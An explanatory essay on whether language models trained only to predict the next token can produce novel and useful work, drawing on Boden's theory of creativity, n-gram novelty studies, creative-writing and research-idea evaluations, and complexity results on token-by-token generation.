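# Why language models trained to predict the next token can produce creative and novel work

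## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers first train them only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of existing writing. Yet systems built this way, such as ChatGPT and Claude, write working computer code, rhymed verse and mathematical arguments that appear to be new. Researchers disagree about whether training on prediction can explain such work, or whether the work is less new than it looks.

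A small case from office life contains most of the puzzle. A user has a spreadsheet with regions in column B, amounts in column C and months in column D, and asks a model to add up the North region's amounts for March. The model answers:

`=SUMIFS(C2:C200,B2:B200,"North",D2:D200,"March")`

SUMIFS is a spreadsheet function that adds the numbers in one range of cells, here C2 to C200, but only from rows where other ranges meet stated conditions. The user pastes the formula into the sheet and gets the right total. Many training texts explain SUMIFS and show similar formulas, but the user made this sheet that morning, so none of them could show which of its columns holds the amounts. The model correctly combined a function it learned in training with column letters from the request.

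The formula is a modest invention, and results in research mathematics are at the other end of the scale. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model produced the disproof in May 2026, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument.

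### How a model is trained and how it writes

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. In Liu's example, "unbelievable" splits into "un", "believ" and "able". The vocabulary, the list of all possible tokens, stays fixed once training starts.

Given any sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. Mathematically, the model is a function p<sub>θ</sub> from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, where θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

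Pretraining is the first and largest stage of that adjustment. At each position in a text, the training program compares the model's next-token distribution with the token that in fact came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the average penalty over a text of N tokens is the log loss (also known as cross-entropy):

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

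With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes θ in many small steps to lower the average loss. A quantity that training raises or lowers in this way is called a training objective. Log loss is the objective of pretraining, and the model at the end of pretraining is called a base model.

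Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers train the model on chosen answers to imitate and on people's preferences between rival answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these stages change the same parameters that pretraining set, rather than adding a detachable filter on top of them. The assistants most people use are post-trained, so their next-token distributions differ from those of their base models.

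A language model writes everything, including the spreadsheet formula and any poem or proof, by running in a loop. The surrounding program passes the request to the model as tokens, receives the next-token distribution, selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the program selects a token that marks the end. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to the next-token distribution, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five.

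### Temperature

The program can sharpen or flatten the next-token distribution before drawing a token from it. A setting called temperature controls this, and people who use language models often treat it as a way to control creativity. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) takes its title from that belief.

The last step inside the model gives every token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature *T* divides each score first:

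$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The formula then gives these probabilities, rounded to whole per cents:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At temperature 1 the division changes nothing, so the program draws from the distribution the model learned. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token, and higher ones bring the three probabilities closer to equal. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the odds between them change. The first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. The formula is undefined at zero, so in practice a program set to 0 always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

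The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probabilities of the states of a physical system. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) cautions that the physical formula covers whole states at once, while a language model's temperature acts on one token at a time, given the tokens already written. Temperature typically plays no part in training, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes. It is applied when the model generates text, and a user can change it without changing the model. Each step therefore has two distributions, one before temperature is applied and one after. *Before and After Temperature* (2026), a study of creative writing by language models, computes both for each token.

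### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is both novel and effective. Minh Kim, who has proposed a numerical measure of creativity, describes this as the definition on which the field has long relied. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2019) says more plainly that the idea must be new and must work. Some researchers add a third condition, such as relevance or surprise, but they agree on these two.

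An output must be both new and effective to count as creative. A random string of characters is almost certainly new but has no use, while a formula copied from a manual may work perfectly but isn't new. Effectiveness is how well an output serves its purpose. In the spreadsheet case, anyone can check this by adding up the March amounts by hand. For a poem, the judgement depends on the reader and the period, and critics may never agree.

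An idea is new only relative to some set of earlier ideas, and the philosopher Margaret Boden gave the best-known answer to which set that should be. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but Boden still counts the girl as creative because she came up with it herself. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is also historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody in history had it before, so far as anyone knows.

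For a language model, "new to the maker" means absent from the training data, and "new to history" means absent from everything people have made. The spreadsheet formula may be new in the first sense, though office workers have typed thousands like it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture may be new in the second. Boden thought historical novelty was the right concern for historians and encyclopaedia readers, but she considered P-creativity crucial for understanding *how* a mind produces ideas. P-creativity is also crucial for understanding how next-token training leads to new work.

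The texts that developers collect are a finite sample from the training distribution, which is the process by which people come to write what they write. An output can be missing from the collected texts and still be typical of that process. Calling an output new because no collected text contains it is therefore a weaker claim than calling it unlike anything the process would produce.

Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas come about:

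- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A physicist compares an atom to the solar system, or a cartoonist draws the London politician Ken Livingstone, a well-known lover of newts, with a newt's crest and tail.
- *Exploratory* creativity stays inside an established style of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds possibilities in it that had gone unnoticed. She compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along.
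- *Transformational* creativity redraws the map. Someone alters the rules of the style, and ideas become thinkable that the old rules had excluded.

The SUMIFS answer is exploratory at most, because the rules of the spreadsheet language already allow it. They also allow an immense number of other formulas, so the achievement is finding the one that fits.

Combination is in one sense the easiest kind of creativity for a machine. Boden remarked that a computer could produce novel combinations forever, but she doubted their value. In creative combination, the ideas need an intelligible link that makes them worth combining. To find and judge such links, a machine would need knowledge about as rich as a person's and ways of linking ideas about as subtle. Boden saw no obstacle in principle, but in 2004 she advised her readers not to expect such a machine soon.

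According to *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), whether a computer that met this standard would "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer, since people who deny that computers can be creative often appeal to consciousness or desires rather than to anything in the product. But evidence can show whether a given output is new and whether it works.

### The sceptical argument

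A language model predicts what comes next, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word of a message, and the keyboard's suggestions are usually bland. Lin lists "glorified autocomplete" among the slogans now in circulation, along with "the average of the internet". For a long time, language models were also used mostly for prediction. The linguist Emily Bender recalls in Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*, that as late as 2020 most people used them as components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, a language model ranked possible transcripts by how much each resembled ordinary text.

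The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by the probabilities with which they combine and "without any reference to meaning". The paper was mainly about the harm that comes from the biases models absorb from their data and from readers' readiness to find intention in fluent text that has none behind it. Creativity was not its topic, but the description spread well beyond the paper, and the American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

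Bender derives the phrase "stochastic parrot" from the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, and "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution. The phrase describes a system that repeats what it has taken in, but not word for word. In a 2021 interview with Tech Brew, she emphasized that the system picks up patterns from its training data and reproduces them. Asked much later about false statements by chatbots, she replied that a model only ever works with likely next words, and that its output is true or useful only by chance.

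Both slogans can serve as short forms of an argument against machine creativity. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train the model only to predict the next token.
2. Prediction rewards the likely continuation.
3. The likely continuation is not new.
4. Therefore, when a model's output looks creative, it is either a copy or a piece of luck.

The first premise describes pretraining. The second is based on log loss, which falls as the model puts more probability on the tokens that people actually wrote. The third is based on the common idea that what is likely is what has happened often before. If all three hold, the two parts of creativity, novelty and usefulness, conflict. A model that keeps to likely tokens will often produce something that works, because people have already found that it does. To produce something new, it must depart from the likely tokens,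 and then only the random draw determines which tokens it produces instead. Raising the temperature makes such departures more frequent, but nothing in the formula favours the useful ones.

On this view, either the training texts contained a nearly identical spreadsheet formula, or random sampling produced the right one by chance. Chance is hard to believe when a model gives correct formulas for one unfamiliar sheet after another, so a sceptic will normally choose the first explanation. Anyone with access to the training texts can test this argument by searching them for what the model wrote.

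## How much of what models write is new

Researchers usually search the training texts for matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A program cuts a model's output into all its overlapping runs of a given length and counts how many never occur in the training texts. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates the count with letters in place of tokens. If the training text is "hello" and "world" and the output is "lloyd", then one of the five letters is new (the y), as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both runs of four. The share of new runs rises with length because a long run can be old only if every shorter run inside it is also old.

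A high share of new token runs in a model's output means little on its own. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different runs of ten tokens, and a training collection of a few hundred billion tokens contains only a tiny fraction of them. Most of the possible runs are gibberish, but so many make sense that almost anything a person writes will contain ten-token runs that nobody has written before. The useful comparison is between how often models repeat their training texts and how often people repeat the same texts by accident.

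### Searching the training texts

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the text written by four early models was new, using a set of tests called RAVEN. Three of the models were trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia articles. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2, was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. The researchers gave each model 1,000 openings from texts that were not in its training data, had it write roughly 1,000 words after each one, and compared the result with the human author's continuation.

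Short word sequences were new less often in the models' text than in human text. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human continuations. Of three-word sequences, 17% to 22% were new, compared with 31%. Most sequences of five or more words were new for every model, and beyond six words, a larger share was new in the models' text than in the human text. In the text of Transformer-XL, one of the Wikipedia models, 74% of sentences had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also coined words, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified".

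The same models sometimes copied at great length. McCoy and colleagues found several cases in which GPT-2's entire continuation of a prompt, more than 1,000 words, was copied from its training texts. They suspected that models reproduce passages that appear many times in training. The Wikipedia training set includes 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, an English rowing contest, and these articles share many sentences. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same 100-word passage from these articles, and that passage occurs 56 times in the training set. In general, long copied passages were far more frequent in the training texts than passages picked at random.

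RAVEN also offers evidence on the sceptic's claim that a model's text can be new only by being less useful. Every change to the sampling settings that made the text more novel also lowered its quality, which the researchers measured roughly by how improbable the text was under a second language model. Still, GPT-2 came close to human text on both novelty and quality at the same setting, though the Wikipedia models did not. The quality measure has a known flaw, which is that dull and repetitive text also gets a high probability. When the researchers read GPT-2's text themselves, they found that the grammar was good but the text fairly often failed to make sense, for example because sentences contradicted each other.

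Three years later Merrill and colleagues repeated the search on a much larger scale. They studied Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and indexed the models' whole training set, the Pile, which contains 334 billion tokens. GPT-2's training texts are about 3% of that size. Each Pythia model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens.

The researchers compared the model's output with two kinds of human text and got opposite results. The first was the Pile's validation set, documents that the Pile's makers had held back from training. Compared with these, the largest Pythia model's output looked original at every length. But web collections contain many copies of the same page, so text from the held-back documents often appeared in the training set too. A quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with it, and 2.4% matched it exactly over their full 1,000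 tokens. The second kind was Reddit posts and scientific papers that people had written after the Pile was complete. This comparison is more reliable, and it showed that the model repeated more than people did in runs longer than four tokens.

| Run length | New in Pythia's text | New in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

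This is the reverse of the pattern in RAVEN, where the models were conventional over short runs and original over long ones. Merrill and colleagues think the larger models and training data may explain the difference. Within the Pythia family, larger models copied more. For each token, the researchers measured the longest run ending there that also occurs in the training texts. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest, and 4.7 for later human text. Cautious sampling also increased copying. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of the largest model's ten-token runs were new.

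The sceptic's best evidence from these searches is that larger Pythia models copy more, since the models people use now are far larger than Pythia. But this trend comes from one family of base models, and later developers may have cleaned their data differently or trained against copying, so we can't assume it holds for current assistants. Much of the text that Pythia copied was also boilerplate, such as the opening of the Apache software licence, which occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile and is supposed to be copied word for word.

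Neither search's results fit the claim that a model's good output is mostly copied text. With 93% of ten-token runs new, the claim can hold only if most of the copying is looser than word-for-word repetition, such as paraphrase, which n-gram counts don't detect. If someone replaced every fourth word of a stolen paragraph with a synonym, hardly any four-word run would stay intact, and the paragraph would count as almost wholly new. Merrill and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how new the text is in meaning.

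### New wording and creative wording

New wording is also easy to produce. The spreadsheet formula produces it as soon as the user renames the North region "Zone 14b". To find out how often new wording is also good, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, hired 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from stories in the *New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. The writers judged whether individual expressions made sense by themselves, made sense in context, and were surprising or original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

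The researchers could also score each expression for n-gram novelty, because the training texts of both models are public. They compared these scores with the writers' 8,618 judgements, which include those from a small additional test. In about 91% of the judgements on the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, the expression did not qualify as creative.

That figure is less damaging than it may seem, because the writers called expressions original in only about 7% of all their judgements, so any group of expressions would have had a high failure rate. When n-gram novelty rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a writer would find the expression creative nearly doubled. But a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was the human-written line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words in an ordinary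 order. A writer praised it for its physical vividness and its foreshadowing.

In the two open models' output, wording that was rarer in the training texts was less likely to fit its context. Human passages showed no such link. A person who writes an unusual phrase usually has a reason for it in the story, but the models' unusual phrases apparently often lacked one. This is roughly what the sceptical argument predicts when a model chooses less likely words, although most of these phrases still made sense.

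The additional test covered two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. GPT-5 described someone who "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new by any count, but a writer marked it as wrong for its context. For both models, the odds that an expression was creative were about half those for the human passages. Each model had written only five passages, so the true ratio could be anywhere from under 0.3 to over 0.9. The models were also being compared with skilled writers, since few people could place a story in the *New Yorker*.

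### Word association

Psychologists have long wanted a measure of original thinking that does not depend on anyone's literary taste. One recent answer is the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. A program turns each word into a list of numbers, a vector, such that words people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The score is the average distance over all pairs among the first seven valid words, v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>7</sub>:

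$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

Words used in similar ways have a cosine close to 1, so a pair like "cat" and "dog" adds little to the score, while a pair of unrelated words adds a lot. People who score higher also tend to do better on other creativity tests.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, January 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on this task. Its main comparison used models that were old by the time it was published: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3, GeminiPro and several small open models. Each model produced 500 lists. GPT-4 scored above the human average, GeminiPro matched it, and the others scored below it. The researchers then added models released up to June 2025. Several scored above the human average, but none scored above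 the average of the higher-scoring half of the people.

The high scores are less impressive because the models repeated many of the same words across lists. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, and GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", in 1.4% of lists. The task scores each list separately, so a model can repeat a good list without lowering its score. This hardly matters to a user who wants one list, but it matters a great deal when estimating how many new ideas a model can produce. Repetition does not fully explain the high scores, however, since GPT-4 scored better at a higher temperature, where it repeated itself less. At the highest setting, its average was above 72% of the human scores.

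In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (October 2026), Zhuo, Tong and colleagues extended the test to more recent models. They collected 700 lists from each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-pro, and compared them with lists from 26,585 people. Larger models scored higher, but each further increase in size brought a smaller gain. The same happened when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films from the title and year. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so the researchers had to use outside estimates. The pattern held when they left those two companies out. The researchers also note that the films are real, so a model may have been recalling a plot it seemed to invent.

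Both studies measure only half of creativity, because even a high-scoring list of ten unrelated nouns is not useful and contains no idea that someone could try out. In people, the scores predict creative work because the same person produces both the list and the work, presumably by related processes. Nobody has shown that the scores also predict creative work in language models, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn against assuming that they do.

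### Research ideas

Research proposals are a better test, because experts can judge whether an idea is new and then someone can test whether it works. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of human and model proposals. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, to write one idea each on a set topic, such as how to reduce bias or factual errors in language models. Each researcher had ten days and received $300, with $1,000 more for the five best ideas.

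The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-2024 model run inside a larger program. For each topic, the program retrieved related papers, had the model write 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates. It then ran a tournament in which the model repeatedly chose the better of two proposals. The researchers rewrote all proposals, human and machine, in a uniform style so that reviewers could not tell them apart by tone. 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews.

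The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, and the difference held under several statistical tests. They also rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to settle that point. However, only about 5% of the model's 4,000 ideas per topic, or around 200, remained after near-duplicates were removed. All the topics also concerned prompting, which means wording requests to language models. Projects in this field are cheap and small variations are common, so ideas may be easier to generate there than in chemistry or history.

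A reviewer of a proposal has to guess how the project would turn out. The same Stanford group removed the guesswork in a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), for which 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the earlier pool. The organisers assigned the ideas at random, and experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing who or what had thought of them. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later paper on how research develops, reports the average changes on the reviewers' ten-point scales:

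| Measure | Change for the model's ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas lost more points on effectiveness than on any other measure except the overall score. As proposals, they scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. As finished projects, they scored 4.13 against 4.78, a difference that is not statistically reliable with only 43 projects. The results therefore don't show that the human ideas were better, but the model's lead disappeared, and with it the reason to think that this model had out-invented the experts. Novelty scores also fell, even though carrying out a project does not change what came before it. Presumably some proposals sounded newer than they were, and reviewers could see this once they had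 the complete work.

Both studies used a single model that is now more than two years old. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covered many more models and most of the sciences. The researchers started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted each preprint's research question and the background facts, and a filter removed wording that gave away the authors' answer. One question was why poor borrowers repay small loans more reliably in groups whose members are liable for each other's debts than they do as individuals. The human hypothesis was that members watch and pressure one another. The researchers had 26 models propose answers without seeing the human one, and asked the preprints' authors to rate five of the proposals from 1 to 9.

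Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Average ratings for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true were near the middle of the scale in all fields, and lowest in the social sciences. These ratings seem higher than those in an earlier survey, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), but the comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different questions about different kinds of ideas. In the earlier survey, 110 leaders of research groups gave machine-made ideas an average of 2.4 out of 5 for interest and chose the lowest mark more often than any other.

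Some of Bao and colleagues' findings fit the sceptic's second premise, that prediction rewards the likely continuation. All 26 models proposed "null" hypotheses, which state that two things are *not* connected, less often than the scientists did. The researchers attribute this to the training texts, because journals rarely publish studies that found nothing. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on different texts. Models trained to reason at length before answering proposed a wider range of ideas than the others, whose ideas resembled one another, but they also proposed fewer null hypotheses than the scientists.

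The scientists, too, favored ideas they thought were likely to be true. When they said which ideas they would adopt, an extra point for probable truth counted about two and a half times as much as an extra point for novelty. They also preferred proposals that resembled their own hypotheses, even though they rated those proposals as less novel.

The survey has weaknesses that limit what anyone can infer from it:

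- The authors rated only machine-made ideas and knew that a machine had made them. With no human ideas in the mix, the ratings cannot show whether a colleague would have done better.
- "Novel" meant that an idea added something to the question and background the model had received. An idea could score well and still be familiar to specialists, or published elsewhere.
- About 6% of those invited took part. They resembled the rest in age, publications, citations and past use of AI, but perhaps not in their attitude to it.
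- No one tested the hypotheses, so the ratings have the same defect as the proposal reviews in the Stanford study.
- The newest models in the survey, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025.

Bao and colleagues also used their ratings to check the automatic measures that often stand in for experts. They tested whether the measures could identify which of two ideas the scientist had found more novel. Counts of new word pairs and triples did about as well as chance, and so did language models that scored each idea separately. Human judges also often disagree with each other. In a large set of conference reviews, a second reviewer agreed with the first about which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. So any single figure for the novelty of a model's ideas depends partly on which judges or measures produced it.

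### Closed training data

The companies behind the most widely used models do not publish their training texts, so outsiders cannot repeat the RAVEN search on those models. Saakyan and colleagues therefore confined their main study to the OLMo models, whose training texts are public. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's training data included the word task or discussions of good answers to it. Bao and colleagues checked indirectly by searching a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, a public training collection, for paragraphs from 8,000 of the preprints they studied. Four paragraphs matched, all because of stock phrases. This makes it less likely that the models were trained on those papers, but the sample is a small part of a collection that OpenAI and Google may not have used.

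Finding a text in part of the training data is enough to show that it existed before, but failing to find it shows little, because the rest of the data may contain it. Showing that a text is new in history is even harder, since even the complete training data leaves out much of what people have written and most of what they have said.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing tasks that did not exist when training ended. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues recommend keeping new tests secret until they are used. The user's spreadsheet from that morning is also new to the model, though nobody planned it as a test. Even a model that had stored every published formula would still need a way to choose the one that fits a new sheet.

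## What producing one token at a time does and does not rule out

A language model chooses a text one token at a time and never goes back to change an earlier token. Probability theory shows that this process can still produce a text with an overall design, although the process does limit how much computation goes into each token.

### The chain rule

The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule again and again to a text of *n* tokens gives the chain rule:

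$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

The left side is the probability of a whole document, and every factor on the right comes from a next-token distribution. The equation holds for any process that produces texts. Suppose a diarist writes "Rain fell" on 40% of days, "Rain stopped" on 10% and "Snow fell" on 50%. The first word is "Rain" half the time and "Snow" half the time. After "Rain", the next word is "fell" with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%, and "stopped" with probability 20%. After "Snow", it is always "fell". A program that draws one word at a time from these distributions writes "Rain fell" on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of days. It produces all three entries at the same rates as the diarist, even if the diarist decides on each whole entry before writing it.

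The same calculation works in principle for novels and proofs, so the format excludes no text. Multiplying a document's average log loss per token by its number of tokens gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the entire document. Training on next tokens is therefore equivalent to training on whole documents, leaving aside the computation required, as Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. The sceptic is right that developers pretrain a model only to predict the next token, but this is a much weaker restriction than it seems.

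### The spreadsheet formula, token by token

The chain rule guarantees that suitable next-token distributions exist. The table shows what they should look like in the spreadsheet case, as the model writes `=SUMIFS(C2:C200,B2:B200,"North",D2:D200,"March")` for a sheet with regions in column B, amounts in column C and months in column D. The probabilities are invented, the division into tokens is simplified, and the table leaves out tokens that are almost certain.

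| Next piece | Probability (invented) | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| `SUMIFS` | 0.85 | The request has two conditions, and the simpler function SUMIF accepts only one. |
| `C` | 0.90 | SUMIFS takes the range to add up first, and the amounts are in column C. |
| `200` | 0.30 | Very little, if the user hasn't said how long the sheet is. Row 500 would do as well. |
| `B` | 0.80 | A condition comes next, and the request mentions the region before the month. |
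| `200` again | 0.99 | SUMIFS returns an error unless all its ranges have the same length. |
| `"North"` | 0.97 | Column B holds regions, the user asked for North, and text needs quotation marks. |
| `D2:D200,"March"` | 0.97 | The month is the only condition left. |
| `)` | 0.98 | The formula now contains both conditions. |

The end row is close to a free choice when the model first makes it. Once "200" is in the text, it fixes the length of the other two ranges. An arbitrary choice can thus strictly constrain tokens a few steps later, which is how a text written one token at a time can still fit together.

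Multiplying the eight probabilities gives about 17% for this exact formula. Most of the remaining 83% goes to formulas that are equally correct, such as one that ends at row 500 or puts the month first. Nearly every token is the likely one at its position, yet the whole formula may not appear anywhere in the training texts. This counts against the sceptic's third premise, that the likely continuation is not new. Training with log loss teaches the model to predict each token from everything written so far, which here includes a request about a sheet nobody had seen before this morning.

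A simple phone keyboard cannot do this, because it uses only the last few words. Neither can an n-gram model, which counts how often each word followed each short run of words in its training texts. A trigram model, for example, chooses each word based on the previous two. When it reaches the first quotation mark in the formula, the user's word "North" is much further back than that, so it can only insert whatever most often follows a comma and a quotation mark. Cao and Vempala note that anyone who looks at four or more tokens at a time can easily tell a trigram model's output from grammatical text. Large language models take in the whole request and everything they have written since, up to a limit that is now often hundreds of pages. The comparison to a phone keyboard fairly describes their output format, but not what goes into each prediction.

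### When the right next token is hard to compute

A writer who starts at the end can easily produce the sentence "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" by picking two primes, multiplying them and putting the product at the front. A model that writes from left to right must commit to the number first and then find its prime factors. This is quick for a four-digit number. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a method that would let an ordinary computer finish in a reasonable time, and widely used forms of encryption depend on this difficulty.

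Cao and Vempala turn this example into a proof. They call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text (polynomial time). They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that every efficient program fails at least 99% of the time to factor the product of two random primes, once the primes are long enough. A program that chooses the primes first can produce such sentences with exactly the right probabilities, but when the numbers are long enough, the output distribution of any efficient left-to-right model is almost completely different from the right one.

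The chain rule still holds in this example. After "The prime factors of [a long number] are", the correct next-token distribution puts all its probability on the first digit of the smaller prime, but the model has no efficient way to compute that distribution. The chain rule doesn't limit how hard it is to sample from the distributions it defines, as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*.

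The difficulty depends on the order of writing. A model can easily write "89 × 97 = 8,633" from left to right. Arnon and colleagues also show that a program allowed to insert tokens anywhere can write the factors first and then place their product in front of them. A model with private memory could also pick the primes, remember them and write the product first. The researchers prove that a model without such memory can imitate one with *k* bits of it, using roughly 2<sup>k</sup> times as much computation. Imitating ten bits takes about a thousand times as much computation, and imitating a few hundred is infeasible. None of this helps a model factor a long number supplied by a user, but that task is just as hard for a mathematician or any other known program on an ordinary computer.

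A similar result holds for logic puzzles that give a long list of conditions, such as "A or C is true, or B is false", and ask for values of A, B, C and the other variables that satisfy all of them. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one can take an enormous amount of trial and error. If a text consists of a puzzle followed by a solution, a model must determine whether any complete solution begins with a given value to assign that value the right probability, so predicting the first value already requires the search.

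In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) used puzzles of this kind to construct distributions over texts in which a complete text is easy to score but its next-token probabilities are hard to compute. The result assumes, as is widely believed but unproven, that efficient programs cannot solve all such puzzles even with a moderately long list of precomputed hints. The model's parameters count as hints, so more training data or longer training makes no difference. Only a model whose size grows faster than any fixed power of the text length could get all the probabilities right.

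Many creative problems are also easier to check than to solve. A reader can confirm that a crossword grid fits together much faster than a setter can fill it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty with requirements on a whole text. A model can compute each next-token probability quickly, yet finding its most probable complete text, or sampling exactly from the texts that meet some condition, such as poems with a fixed last line, can still be hard. But the paper's theorems concern the hardest cases as texts grow without limit. They don't rule out any particular poem or proof, and the SUMIFS formula needs no search.

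### Written steps as extra computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text use information from earlier positions. The network processes many positions in parallel, but it has the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. This fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out one after another before producing a token.

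Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and lists a thousand swaps. To give the ball's final position in a single token, a transformer must combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it can write down the ball's position after every swap, each token requires only one small update, and the text stores the result. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

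Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much these written steps add. The amount depends on how the number of steps grows with the length *n* of the input:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, namely problems that need very little memory |
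| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

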